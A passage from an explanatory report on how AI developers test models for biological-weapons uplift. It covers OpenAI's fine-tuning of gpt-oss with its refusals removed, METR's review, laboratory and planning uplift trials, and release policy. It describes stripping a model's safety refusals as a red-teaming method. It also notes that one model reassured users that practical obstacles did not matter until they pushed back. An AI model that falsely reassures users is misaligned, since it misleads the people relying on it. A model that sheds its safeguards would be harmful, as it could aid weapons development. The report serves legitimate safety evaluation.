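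Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and adding the browser. Training on biology material seems to have added much less. In their parallel cybersecurity experiment, where the original model never refused the test questions and browsing helped little, fine-tuning barely raised the scores. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss a lot of reinforcement learning before release, so perhaps more of it could add little capability.

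### Pooling many answers

An attacker could also spend more computing power on each question, for example by asking the model the same multiple-choice question many times and taking the most common answer. Wallace and colleagues tried this on the tacit knowledge test and saw no improvement.

For example, suppose a test consists of true-or-false questions, and the model is right 60% of the time on half of them and 40% of the time on the other half. If it answers each question once, it scores 50% on average. If it answers three times and takes the majority, it is right 64.8% of the time on the first half and 35.2% on the second, so its average score is still 50%. Pooling answers removes careless mistakes, but it also makes the model more consistently wrong about things it has misunderstood.

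The result covers only pooling by majority vote on one biology test. An attacker might get more from a system that rates the answers and picks the best, or from software that divides a long task among several copies of the model. Wallace and colleagues list both as possible ways to improve on their scores. They also describe their training data as fairly small and incomplete, and their tools as basic.

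### Was gpt-oss below the threshold?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that gpt-oss had not reached High, even after fine-tuning with the company's own training system. This seems reasonable. The model still scored below the experts on two tests of practical troubleshooting after a serious attempt to improve it, and it was no better overall than a model already rated below High.

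But if OpenAI had rated o3 wrongly, comparing gpt-oss with o3 would repeat the mistake. There was also little room for error. In July 2025, the month before it released gpt-oss, OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology. A modest improvement in elicitation could have mattered more for gpt-oss than for a model far from the High threshold.

### Halving the biology data

Before training gpt-oss to refuse requests, OpenAI filtered hazardous material out of the model's pretraining data (the text from which a model first learns) and cut several biology datasets by about half. This should make a model worse at biology, so an attacker might gain a lot by training it on the missing data.

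To check whether halving the biology data had reduced gpt-oss's ability in biology, Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that had similar scores on general benchmarks and whose biology data had not been halved. They removed the refusals from both models with the same training and gave them the same biology tests. If the halving had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse than o4-mini, but its scores were about where its general ability would predict.

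The researchers took this as a sign that filtering gives no easy protection, and that attackers may not get quick gains from further pretraining on biology. The second conclusion is weaker than the first, because halving a dataset may leave at least one copy of most of the important facts, so putting the other half back might add little. Restoring documents that OpenAI had removed completely could add more, and the researchers list this among the things they didn't test. The two models compared also differ in other ways, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

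More thorough filtering seems to help. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites research in which removing text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning that material as safeguards added after pretraining did. The two results are compatible if it matters more whether the model ever saw the dangerous material than how often it saw biology in general.

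### An unequal comparison

OpenAI fine-tuned its own model and gave it tools, but it didn't do the same for DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking. The researchers acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the worst those models could do, and say they lacked the capacity to fine-tune every model in the comparison.

Let *G* be the score of fine-tuned gpt-oss and *R* the score of a rival as tested. Let *C<sub>G</sub>* and *C<sub>R</sub>* be the two models' ceilings under the same effort budget. The question about marginal risk concerns *C<sub>G</sub>* − *C<sub>R</sub>*, but the study measured *G* − *R*. The measured lead is too large by

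(*C<sub>R</sub>* − *R*) − (*C<sub>G</sub>* − *G*),

which is the ability that OpenAI left undiscovered in the rival, less the ability it left undiscovered in its own model. Since it worked much harder on its own model, this is probably a positive number. With invented scores, gpt-oss might lead by 71% to 66%, and the same training might then take the rival to 74%. A lead of five points would have become a deficit of three.

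This seriously weakens the finding that fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable open-weight model in biology. It also means that readers can't conclude from the competing models' scores that those models were below High. An estimate of the existing danger based on those scores would probably be too low.

This unequal treatment strengthens the conclusion that gpt-oss added little marginal risk, provided OpenAI found most of what its own model could do. If gpt-oss was only slightly ahead of models that nobody had tried to improve, its lead over improved versions of them would probably be even smaller. The absolute judgement that gpt-oss was below High is unaffected, because it doesn't depend on the other open models.

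OpenAI also made a fairer comparison, between the released gpt-oss without browsing and the other open models as released. On most tests, at least one of the other models scored at or near gpt-oss's level. However, this comparison doesn't test retraining, and the models might respond to it differently.

The marginal risk finding also depended on timing. OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out partway through the study, and OpenAI relied on their scores when it concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. If the study had finished a few weeks earlier, gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance. The think tank CFG adds that DeepSeek and Alibaba, which makes Qwen, released open models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations.

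A developer that considers only marginal risk could therefore justify each release by comparing it with the one before. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of small steps could bring open models to High or Critical without any single release looking like a large change, so they want developers to consider absolute risk as well.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticise its method before the release. METR worked from an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts from a fine-tuned version of o4-mini. OpenAI asked for recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. It did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was a good idea.

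METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. After reading the published paper, it judged that OpenAI had implemented five of the six and partly addressed the other.

| Urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|
| Check that the protocol test is reliable | Corrected the test and ran all the models again |
| Fine-tune on material closer to the protocol test | Added such material |
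| Show how scores change with more computation per question | Published this for one test |
| State the attacker's assumed computing power, skill and data | Added a description of the attacker |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Published results for a version with only the refusals removed |
| Give clear criteria for rating a model High | Partly addressed |

The check on the protocol test had the most direct effect on the evidence. METR reports that an earlier version of the test overestimated how well models performed. o3 had beaten the expert baselines on all four biology tests that OpenAI was then using except the protocol test, so a misleadingly high score there could have made a model look as if it had passed the last test before High. OpenAI says that it reran o3 with certain websites blocked and added a new test whose answers were not online, so part of the problem may have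 been that models were looking up the answers.

OpenAI tested the study's central claim by following the recommendation to add material that trained gpt-oss to find errors in protocols. The model still fell short, and its low score is more informative because a lack of such training can't explain it.

METR was less satisfied with OpenAI's response on the criteria for High, because OpenAI said it had internal thresholds but did not share them. OpenAI did less on the less urgent recommendations. By METR's count, it adopted five of seven recommendations on elicitation and two of six on additional evaluations. The totals in METR's table add up to eight of 17, while OpenAI counts nine. The difference may come from the recommendation that OpenAI partly addressed.

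OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from all its reviewers and acted on 11, including nine of the 12 marked urgent. It declined one urgent recommendation to let the model make several attempts at every test and keep the best, which bears directly on the capability ceiling. OpenAI replied that it had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little further gain. It had seen only small gains in cybersecurity, but that isn't much evidence about biology, where removing refusals and adding a browser had helped far more. One recommendation criticised the protocol test as an imperfect measure of real troubleshooting, but OpenAI declined to drop it because no other test gave the same information.

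### Similar work in 2026

At least one other developer, Thinking Machines Lab, has since published something similar. It released Inkling in July 2026 and a smaller version two weeks later. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) reports "a fine-tuning study to elicit worst-case capabilities". The company also tested the models in their ordinary form and had four outside organisations examine Inkling before release. One of them, FAR.AI, looked at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as well as cybersecurity.

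Thinking Machines Lab used altered versions of the models, which it calls "refusal-suppressed variants" in the model cards, to estimate what the models could do without safeguards. This corresponds to the first stage of OpenAI's study. The company doesn't describe a second stage in which it trained the models to be better at biology, and it gives no scores for the altered versions. It concluded that neither model was likely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

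That conclusion may well be right. Inkling scored below several other open models on many general benchmarks, and in OpenAI's study most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser. But without scores, readers can't tell how close the models came to any threshold or how they compared with their rivals once the refusals were gone. The company was also mainly asking about marginal risk, so its answer depends on how well anyone has measured the other open models.

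Z.AI, the Chinese developer that worked with the safety organisation Concordia AI on the framework by Tse and colleagues, released GLM-5.3 more gradually. Citing the risk of misuse, it first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A staged release gives a developer time to act on what testers find before anyone else has the weights. It doesn't replace malicious fine-tuning, because partners who test a model without retraining it will not discover what retraining could add.

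## Measuring what people achieve with the model

Nearly every result so far is a score for a model working by itself, but capability thresholds are mostly about how much a model helps people. A model could answer hard virology questions and still be of little use to a novice who doesn't know what to ask, can't spot a wrong answer, or understands the advice but ruins the sample.

Evaluators can instead measure uplift directly by giving some people the model, giving others only the internet, and comparing what the two groups manage to do. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that a quiz score isn't enough. Evaluators, it says, need tests that involve real people and resemble the feared scenario, and they should compare the model with the most easily accessible alternative.

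Written tests have also become less informative. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed public multiple-choice benchmarks for biological risk and found that most saturated quickly. Models soon scored so close to the maximum that the tests could no longer separate a good model from a better one. Companies could once cite scores below the experts' as evidence of low risk. METR (2026) argues that companies now need trials with people because models beat the experts on most of these tests.

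### How an uplift trial works

Suppose the developer that worried about cricket now wants to know whether its model could turn a beginner into a competent umpire. It recruits 20 beginners and randomly assigns ten to use the model and the internet, and ten to a control group that uses only the internet. Random assignment matters because the keenest beginners might all pick the model if they could choose. Everyone gets a week to prepare and then umpires a practice match. A panel that doesn't know who had the model watches the recordings and passes or fails each person.

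Suppose three of ten people pass in the control group and six of ten pass in the model group. The developer can report the uplift as a ratio (twice as many passed) or as a difference (30 percentage points). It should give both, since a rise from 1% to 2% is also a doubling but a difference of only one percentage point.

Twenty people is too few to be confident that the model helped at all. If the model made no difference, and the same nine people would have passed in either group, chance alone would put six or more of them in the model group about 18% of the time. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from a loss of 12 percentage points to a gain of 72. With 100 people in each group and the same pass rates, the interval would narrow to a gain of between 17 and 43 points.

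Hard tasks make this worse, because the comparison depends on the number of successes as well as the number of participants. If only one person in 20 can complete a task, a trial with 200 people will produce about ten successes, and a few lucky or unlucky participants can reverse the result. The tasks that matter most for biological risk are hard, so they need large trials.

### Trials of written plans

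In the cheapest version of an uplift trial, participants write a plan but never carry it out. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review two early trials of this kind, both of which found little effect. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and found at most a mild improvement in accuracy, which was not statistically significant. Half of the participants were biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and the other half were students, according to the forum post *OpenAI report also finds no effect of current LLMs*. The think tank RAND found no significant difference in viability between attack plans written with and without a language model.

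By 2025 the results looked different. For its Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

| Group | Average score | Uplift over control |
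|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70× |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53× |

Anthropic had decided that uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5× or more would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's 2.53× was under the lower figure, but the company thought it too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards. That caution was reasonable, because the groups were so small that the true uplift could easily have been above 2.8×. If the 13 points are the spread between participants, a rough 95% interval for Opus 4's uplift runs from about 1.7× to 3.7×. If they are a margin of error on the averages, the interval is wider, from about 1.4× to 4.4×.

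No model, however dangerous, could have reached the upper limit of 5× in this trial, because the control group averaged 25% and a perfect set of plans would have scored only four times as high. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of 0.8, would also have been out of reach if it means a gain of 80 percentage points. A ratio can be a poor measure when the control group already does fairly well.

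A grader can give credit for each sound step, but one fatal mistake is enough to make a real project fail, so 63% also doesn't mean a 63% chance of success. Every participant's plan contained critical failures. The Opus 4 group made substantially fewer of them than the control group, which suggests that the model helped. But Anthropic calls text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies for real-world scenarios", because writing a plan doesn't test whether someone can get the materials, has the hands-on skill, or would keep going after repeated failures.

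Few developers were running human uplift trials. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed seven companies and credited only Anthropic with one. OpenAI's GPT-4 trial was more than a year old by then.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

To find out whether a model helps people do practical work, researchers have to test them in a laboratory. Early trials were very small. Anthropic ran one in 2024 with eight participants and saw no uplift, though both groups did surprisingly well at basic procedures. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes another small pilot, which gave people with no laboratory experience either the internet alone or the internet and ChatGPT o1.

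The first large trial took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people in the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, half were studying biological subjects, and none had more than two weeks' practical experience of the main methods. They fairly closely match the people described in the lower thresholds, though they may be slightly less qualified than Anthropic's example of someone with a science degree.

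All participants had four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet. The researchers blocked chatbots and AI search summaries for this group, so its conditions reasonably approximate those of 2021, which OpenAI uses as its baseline.

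Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to work through five harmless tasks. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and allowed unlimited attempts. Three of the tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) made up the core sequence, and the main outcome was whether a person completed all three. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The researchers had registered the main outcome in advance, so they couldn't pick a more favorable one later.

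| Outcome | Models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The group with the models did very slightly worse on the main outcome. But there were only nine successes across both groups, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is consistent with the models cutting people's chances of success by three quarters, and also with more than doubling them.

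Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes than they saw. They assumed completion rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them, and a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the completion rate they saw in the control group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

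The other outcomes are more favorable to the models. In cell culture, the model group succeeded about six days earlier. Its success rate was also higher, a difference that was not quite statistically significant among all participants (P = 0.059) but was significant among the regular attenders (P = 0.025). With several tasks and two ways of counting participants, one such result could be due to chance. The researchers also split the four later tasks into 22 steps. The model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all except the final step of the DNA assembly task.

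After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks in a single statistical model. They estimated an uplift of 1.42× on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74× to 2.62× and a probability of about 85% that the AI models helped at all. This is probably the best summary of the trial, but it deserves less weight because the analysis was unplanned.

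The upper end of that interval is just below the 2.8× that Anthropic had treated as acceptable for written plans. This offers little reassurance, because Anthropic's figure compares the average marks of two sets of plans, whereas this one compares the proportions of people who completed a task. Chan and colleagues warn against comparing uplift figures directly across such different kinds of study.

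### Why good test scores didn't become good laboratory work

According to METR, OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. If o3 had made novices anywhere near as capable as those experts, the difference in the laboratory should have been obvious even in a trial with little statistical power.

One explanation is that the tests measure how well a model answers questions written by specialists, who use technical language and include the relevant details. A novice may leave out the detail that matters, and may not recognise a bad answer. The transcripts fit this explanation, since the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials in the DNA assembly task. People with the models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but asked for the right ones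 at a similar rate.

Anthropic has seen the same thing with much newer models. In its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried them forward. Until users pushed back, the model tended to reassure them that practical obstacles weren't a problem. Trained users therefore have an advantage that testing the model alone would not measure, which suggests that the same model could help a biology graduate more than a complete beginner.

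A second explanation is that text is a poor way to teach physical skills. Both groups in the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. Over the eight weeks, people with the models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. The researchers suggest that some skills, such as keeping a sample free from contamination, are easier to learn by watching a demonstration than by reading text.

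This second explanation can't fully account for the results. Cell culture depends heavily on that kind of skill, yet more than half the control group managed it, far more than the researchers had expected. People had much more trouble with DNA assembly, where they needed the models to analyse sequences and choose materials, which is closer to the knowledge-based work that models are supposed to be good at. Chan and colleagues cite a later analysis arguing that people overstate tacit knowledge as a barrier, and the cell culture result gives that argument some support.

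It also makes the trial less reassuring about today's models. A better chatbot might not change much if novices had failed mainly because they lacked manual skill, but if they failed partly because the 2025 models got sequences wrong, a model that gets them right could have a larger effect. Hong and colleagues point out that newer tools built specially for biology already make significantly fewer such errors.

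Another study tested novices on work they could do entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). That figure is a ratio of odds, and accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to a little over 17%. This is still a much larger effect than the 1.42× in the laboratory, and the novices with language models often did about as well as the models working alone, or as human experts.

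The contrast suggests that physical work accounts for part of the gap between test scores and uplift. One exception was a set of long virology tasks that involved no laboratory work, on which people with models scored 53% and people without them 58%, a difference small enough to be chance. Length may therefore also be a difficulty, since a person who has to combine many pieces of advice has more chances to go wrong than one who asks a single question. But the participants in Anthropic's planning trial also did long written work, and Opus 4 seemed to help them a great deal. The two results are hard to reconcile without knowing more about how each set of graders awarded marks.

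No fixed rule converts a benchmark score into uplift. A low score on a well-run test is still useful, since a model that can't answer the questions can hardly give users the answers. A high score shows that the model can supply the knowledge, but not how many people can use it.

### Expert teams with Claude Mythos

Novice trials provide little evidence about the upper thresholds. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns a well-resourced team that uses a model in place of a world-leading specialist. To assess this, the company has run exercises in which small teams get 16 hours to solve a difficult problem.

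In the September 2026 exercise with Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic and Frontier Design Group paired five PhD-level biologists with expert users of language models. The teams had to devise a defence against a hypothetical crop disease. Two teams had plant disease specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but independent graders couldn't reliably tell which kind of team had written a report, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure.

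This is some evidence that the model can replace specialists. Anthropic agreed with Frontier Design Group that generalists had largely overcome the gap in expertise in this scenario. But because all five teams had the model, we can't tell how large the gap would have been without it, and five teams are too few to detect a moderate difference. The plant specialists were also not necessarily among the few world-leading people that CB-2 is about.

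The November exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 used two scenarios, one on bacteriophages and one on rare earths, with 16 participants in each. Mowshowitz quotes the main results from Anthropic's system card. Graders estimated that someone without the model would need 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports. The equivalent estimate for Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in September and judged it only modestly different from Mythos 5.1. Thirteen participants in the bacteriophage scenario and 14 in the rare-earth scenario said they could not have done the task in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2.

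If a working day is eight hours, the teams did 15 days' work in two, a speed-up of about 7.5 times, compared with 4.2 times for Opus 5.5 two months earlier. These figures are based on the graders' guesses, because nobody tried to reproduce the reports without the model. The participants' opinions have the same weakness. In the laboratory trial, people's beliefs about how much a model helped, or would have helped, changed a good deal over eight weeks and differed from the results.

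The estimate also describes how long it would take to produce the same reports, none of which scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A model that saves a team 13 days on a plan that probably wouldn't work has only saved it some reading and computation. A team with millions of dollars and several PhDs can easily do 15 days of ordinary scientific work itself, but would find it harder to get the judgement of a world-leading specialist. The feasibility score therefore matters more for CB-2 than the time saved.

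These results are again much less impressive than the model family's test scores. Mythos 5.1 scored 58% on the virology test, far above the expert average. Yet the biologists who worked with it in separate tests gave it a median uplift rating of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. None of the experts rated it level with a world-leading specialist, but their ratings varied widely. Of the three chemists, two considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert and the third gave it zero. With so few raters, replacing one of them could noticeably change the average.

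More broadly, Mowshowitz isn't convinced that exercises of this kind will reveal in advance that somebody can get around the weaknesses that now hold these models back. Each new model does modestly better than the last, and he expects somebody to manage it at some point. A team that finds the right way of working in its third month would have looked unremarkable in its first two days.

### Can trials with people understate the ceiling too?

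A trial with people measures the combined effect of the model's maximum capability and the participants' ability to use it, according to METR's post on the laboratory trial, written by one of the people who ran it. The ceiling depends on the best result, but a trial normally reports an average over all participants, including those who barely tried the model.

In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants given access to a model never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might contain the information a model needs to identify the problem. A real attacker could spend months learning to use a model. Hong and colleagues say explicitly that their results may not be suitable as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

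The usual reply is that thresholds like CB-1 are about ordinary people with basic training, so a trial should test ordinary people. The trial data also give some reason to doubt that heavier use would have helped. Participants who used the models more, or uploaded more images, did no better at cell culture than those who did so less. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone whose cells keep dying has more reason to ask for help. A better test would randomly assign some participants to a much longer course in using the models. Pairing biologists with language-model experts, as Anthropic has done, also addresses the problem, but only for that type of team.

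An average can also hide large gains by a few people. If a model turned five people in 100 into competent virologists and made no difference to the rest, it would be considerably dangerous even though the average uplift was small. A trial with nine successes can't detect a pattern like that. Evaluators could look at the best participants instead of the average, but the best of 77 people will have done well partly by luck, and so will the best people in the control group.

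Trials can also err in the other direction. Hong and colleagues gave people a working laboratory, supplied the materials, divided the work into separate tasks and paid everyone by the hour. An attacker would have to arrange all of this without attracting attention. But participants couldn't work on the tasks outside the sessions or ask anyone for help, as an attacker might. According to METR's post, nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate the real effect.

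Trials are also slow. The laboratory trial took eight weeks to run, after four people had spent more than a year on the project, and the results appeared six months after it ended. METR counts four frontier models that came out during the trial. GPT-5 was available to participants for only about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last week. The products changed too. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a system, launched three weeks into the trial, that could carry out research in several steps, operate a web browser and run commands on a computer. A company that releases a model a few weeks after finishing it can't wait for a study like this.

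METR's post proposes running large trials alongside the release schedule, perhaps twice a year, and using them to check the faster tests that companies run on every model. If novices gained little from a model that scored 50% on some benchmark, a company could be somewhat reassured about the next model that scores 50%. But the next model usually scores higher, and once a benchmark has saturated, two models with the same score can differ greatly in how much they help people.

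The proposal also assumes that a company can tighten its safeguards if a later trial reveals a higher risk. This is reasonable for a closed model, provided the risk in the meantime is tolerable. The post accepts that the argument does not hold for irreversible releases, so the developer of an open-weight model would need the trial results before release.

Money limits these trials less than the shortage of people who can run them well. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to create the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model to one already under way is fairly easy. Companies also decide which models justify a trial. Anthropic, for example, says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely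 to change its assessment.

By late 2026 the models in the trial were more than a year old, so we can't infer much about GPT-6.2 Astra or Mythos 5.2 from its finding of no significant uplift. A positive result would have stayed relevant for longer, since people who could do something with a 2025 model can presumably do it with a stronger one. The control group's results will remain useful, however. Specialists had disagreed widely about how much novices could do without AI, and there is now a figure of about 7% for one sequence of tasks under one set of conditions. METR's post suggests that such a baseline would make it much easier for policymakers to interpret a gain of, say, 15 percentage points in a future trial.

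Trials with expert teams would help most with current decisions, because the open question about the leading models is whether they can help experts develop something new. These trials are also the hardest to run. Expert teams are harder to recruit than undergraduates, and there is no established procedure to grade an original design against. The work would also need stricter oversight, because a successful participant might produce something dangerous. METR's post argues that these difficulties can be overcome and that researchers should start piloting expert trials now, while there is still time to discover which trial designs don't work.

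## Acting when a threshold cannot be ruled out

A developer usually has to decide on a new model's safeguards within weeks, long before a trial with people could produce results. At that point, its tests may show only that the capability ceiling is somewhere near the threshold. Developers have dealt with this uncertainty in two opposed ways. On the precautionary view, a developer should apply a threshold's safeguards once it can no longer rule out that the model has crossed that threshold. On the marginal-risk view, it should go ahead with the release if the model would add little or no risk beyond that of the models people can already use.

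### The rule-out standard

In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic sorts its tests into rule-out and rule-in tests. Any model above the threshold should do well on a rule-out test, so a poor score is evidence that the model is below it. A rule-in test is harder, often involves a trial with people, and can give positive evidence that a model has crossed the threshold. Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests. Once a model does well on those, the developer has lost its evidence that the model is below the threshold but still has no proof that the model is above it.

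Opus 4 was in roughly this position. Anthropic gave it two long, multi-step virology tasks and decided that a score below 50% would rule a model out, a score above 80% would rule it in, and anything in between would call for more evaluation.

| Model | First virology task | Second virology task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 83% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 63.5% |

Opus 4 passed the upper bar on one task but not on the other. Some of its other results were less worrying. It beat the experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below the bar of 27, and the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had beaten them on 18. Anthropic hadn't determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but concluded that it could no longer rule this out. The threshold's wording was close to that of today's CB-1.

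Sonnet 4 fell between the two bars on both tasks, yet Anthropic judged it below the threshold. The company relied on other evidence, including Deloitte's finding that Sonnet 4 performed much like Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had already cleared. The decision was defensible, but it shows how much judgement the standard involves. Since test scores are only lower bounds on capability, a developer can never strictly rule out a threshold and can only decide that the chance that the model has reached it is too small to act on.

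Anthropic's policy at the time put the burden of proof on the company. When it announced the new safeguards, Anthropic said it had to add them if a model reached a threshold or if the company hadn't yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" one.

### Three decisions in 2025

Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards that included classifiers to block help with weapons and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights. OpenAI made similar decisions that summer when it treated ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 as High.

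| Model | Released | What the developer said it lacked | Main reason for acting anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | A determination that the model had crossed the threshold | Anthropic could not rule it out |
| ChatGPT agent | July 2025 | "Definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm | Small gains over models that were already close to High |
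| GPT-5 | August 2025 | The same | Readiness for later, more capable updates |

The evidence on ChatGPT agent was mixed. It scored no higher than earlier models on virology troubleshooting and below the experts on laboratory protocols. But on ten very hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature, it got four right, while o3 averaged 1.5. Seven specialists each spent three to five hours with a version that did not refuse requests. They thought it could help graduate students a great deal, but also that its mistakes could delay a semi-experienced person by months.

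OpenAI reasoned that several recent improvements might each look minor but could together take a model over the threshold. Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI's Boaz Barak, who said the company couldn't be sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but that releasing it without safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

OpenAI's reasoning for GPT-5 was a little different. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the model was still "on the cusp" of High, and OpenAI applied the safeguards mainly to prepare for future updates.

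Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) makes a similar case for acting early. The company wanted its protections in place before it needed them, and expected to need practice at improving them. It also noted that determining a model's status takes longer as the model nears a threshold. A developer that waits for proof would therefore go without safeguards longest when the danger is most plausible. The developer can drop the precaution if it proves unnecessary, and Anthropic said it might do so for Opus 4. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security non-profit, recommends the ChatGPT agent decision as an example for other developers.

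Later events support the argument about practice. By August 2026, Anthropic's assessments showed that Claude Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, and the company had by then been running its classifiers for over a year. This does not establish whether the 2025 models had crossed their thresholds. The laboratory trial from summer 2025 found no significant uplift, so one or more of the three decisions may well have been a false alarm.

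### What a release adds

All three models were closed, so their developers could release them with classifiers and monitoring. For a model intended for open-weight release, the only reliable precaution is to keep the weights private.

Wallace and colleagues say that this lack of useful safeguards after release led OpenAI to give more weight to "differential harm", or marginal risk, for gpt-oss than it had for earlier models. Considering only the added harm can make sense even though the release is irreversible, because somebody planning an attack will presumably use the best model they can download. Withholding a weaker model would not hinder them, but it would deprive everyone else who would have used it.

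Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) relies on this argument. Code World Model (CWM) is a fairly small open-weight model for writing and reasoning about code. Meta compared it with three open-weight models that were already public, using the settings their developers recommended. The results on SecureBio's tests were typical.

| | Virology (text only) | Human pathogens | Molecular biology |
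|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 22.0% | 31.0% | 33.0% |
| CWM | 23.8% | 31.2% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 25.7% | 33.2% | 38.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 27.3% | 39.4% | 41.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 40.7% | 48.1% | 47.4% |

The margins of error for the models are about six to nine points, so CWM may not be worse than Qwen3-Coder. But CWM scored lowest on eight of the nine biology and chemistry tests for which Meta gives exact figures, and it didn't score highest on the ninth. Meta concluded that CWM added no catastrophic risk beyond what already existed, and released the weights.

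CWM was also about level with human experts on all three tests in the table. For Opus 4, Anthropic had set its bar on the virology test at the experts' average, and CWM's score would have been just above it. Anthropic wouldn't have treated that score as decisive, because Sonnet 3.7 had already passed the same bar and the company considered the test saturated. But a developer following the rule-out standard would have needed some other reason to think CWM was below the threshold. Meta didn't need one, because its argument depended only on CWM not being ahead of the other models.

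Meta left out malicious fine-tuning because it assumed a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. It plans to explore such fine-tuning in future evaluations. The models refused few of Meta's biology questions, so refusals probably don't distort the comparison much. The comparison could still be wrong if CWM would gain more from further training than the other models would.

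OpenAI used both kinds of argument for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say that OpenAI decided to release the model partly because of evidence that it was below High and partly because of evidence that its release would add little.

### One score, two decisions

Suppose the developer that doesn't want its models to discuss cricket has built a new model. Its policy still requires safeguards on any model that could score 65% on the quiz. The new model scores 61% after retraining, and the evaluators think there is a 20% chance that somebody more skilful could get it to 65%. Another company's open-weight model, which anyone can download, scores 63% after similar retraining. These numbers and those that follow are invented.

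A precautionary developer would add the safeguards, because it can't dismiss a 20% chance. A developer that considers marginal risk would release the model without them, because cricket enthusiasts can already get a slightly better model.

To choose between these policies, we need to know what each kind of mistake costs. Let *p* be the chance that the model's ceiling is at or above the threshold. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, which is a model with safeguards it didn't need, and *M* the cost of a miss, which is a model without safeguards it did need. Then the expected costs are

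- with safeguards: (1 − *p*) × *F*
- without safeguards: *p* × *M*.

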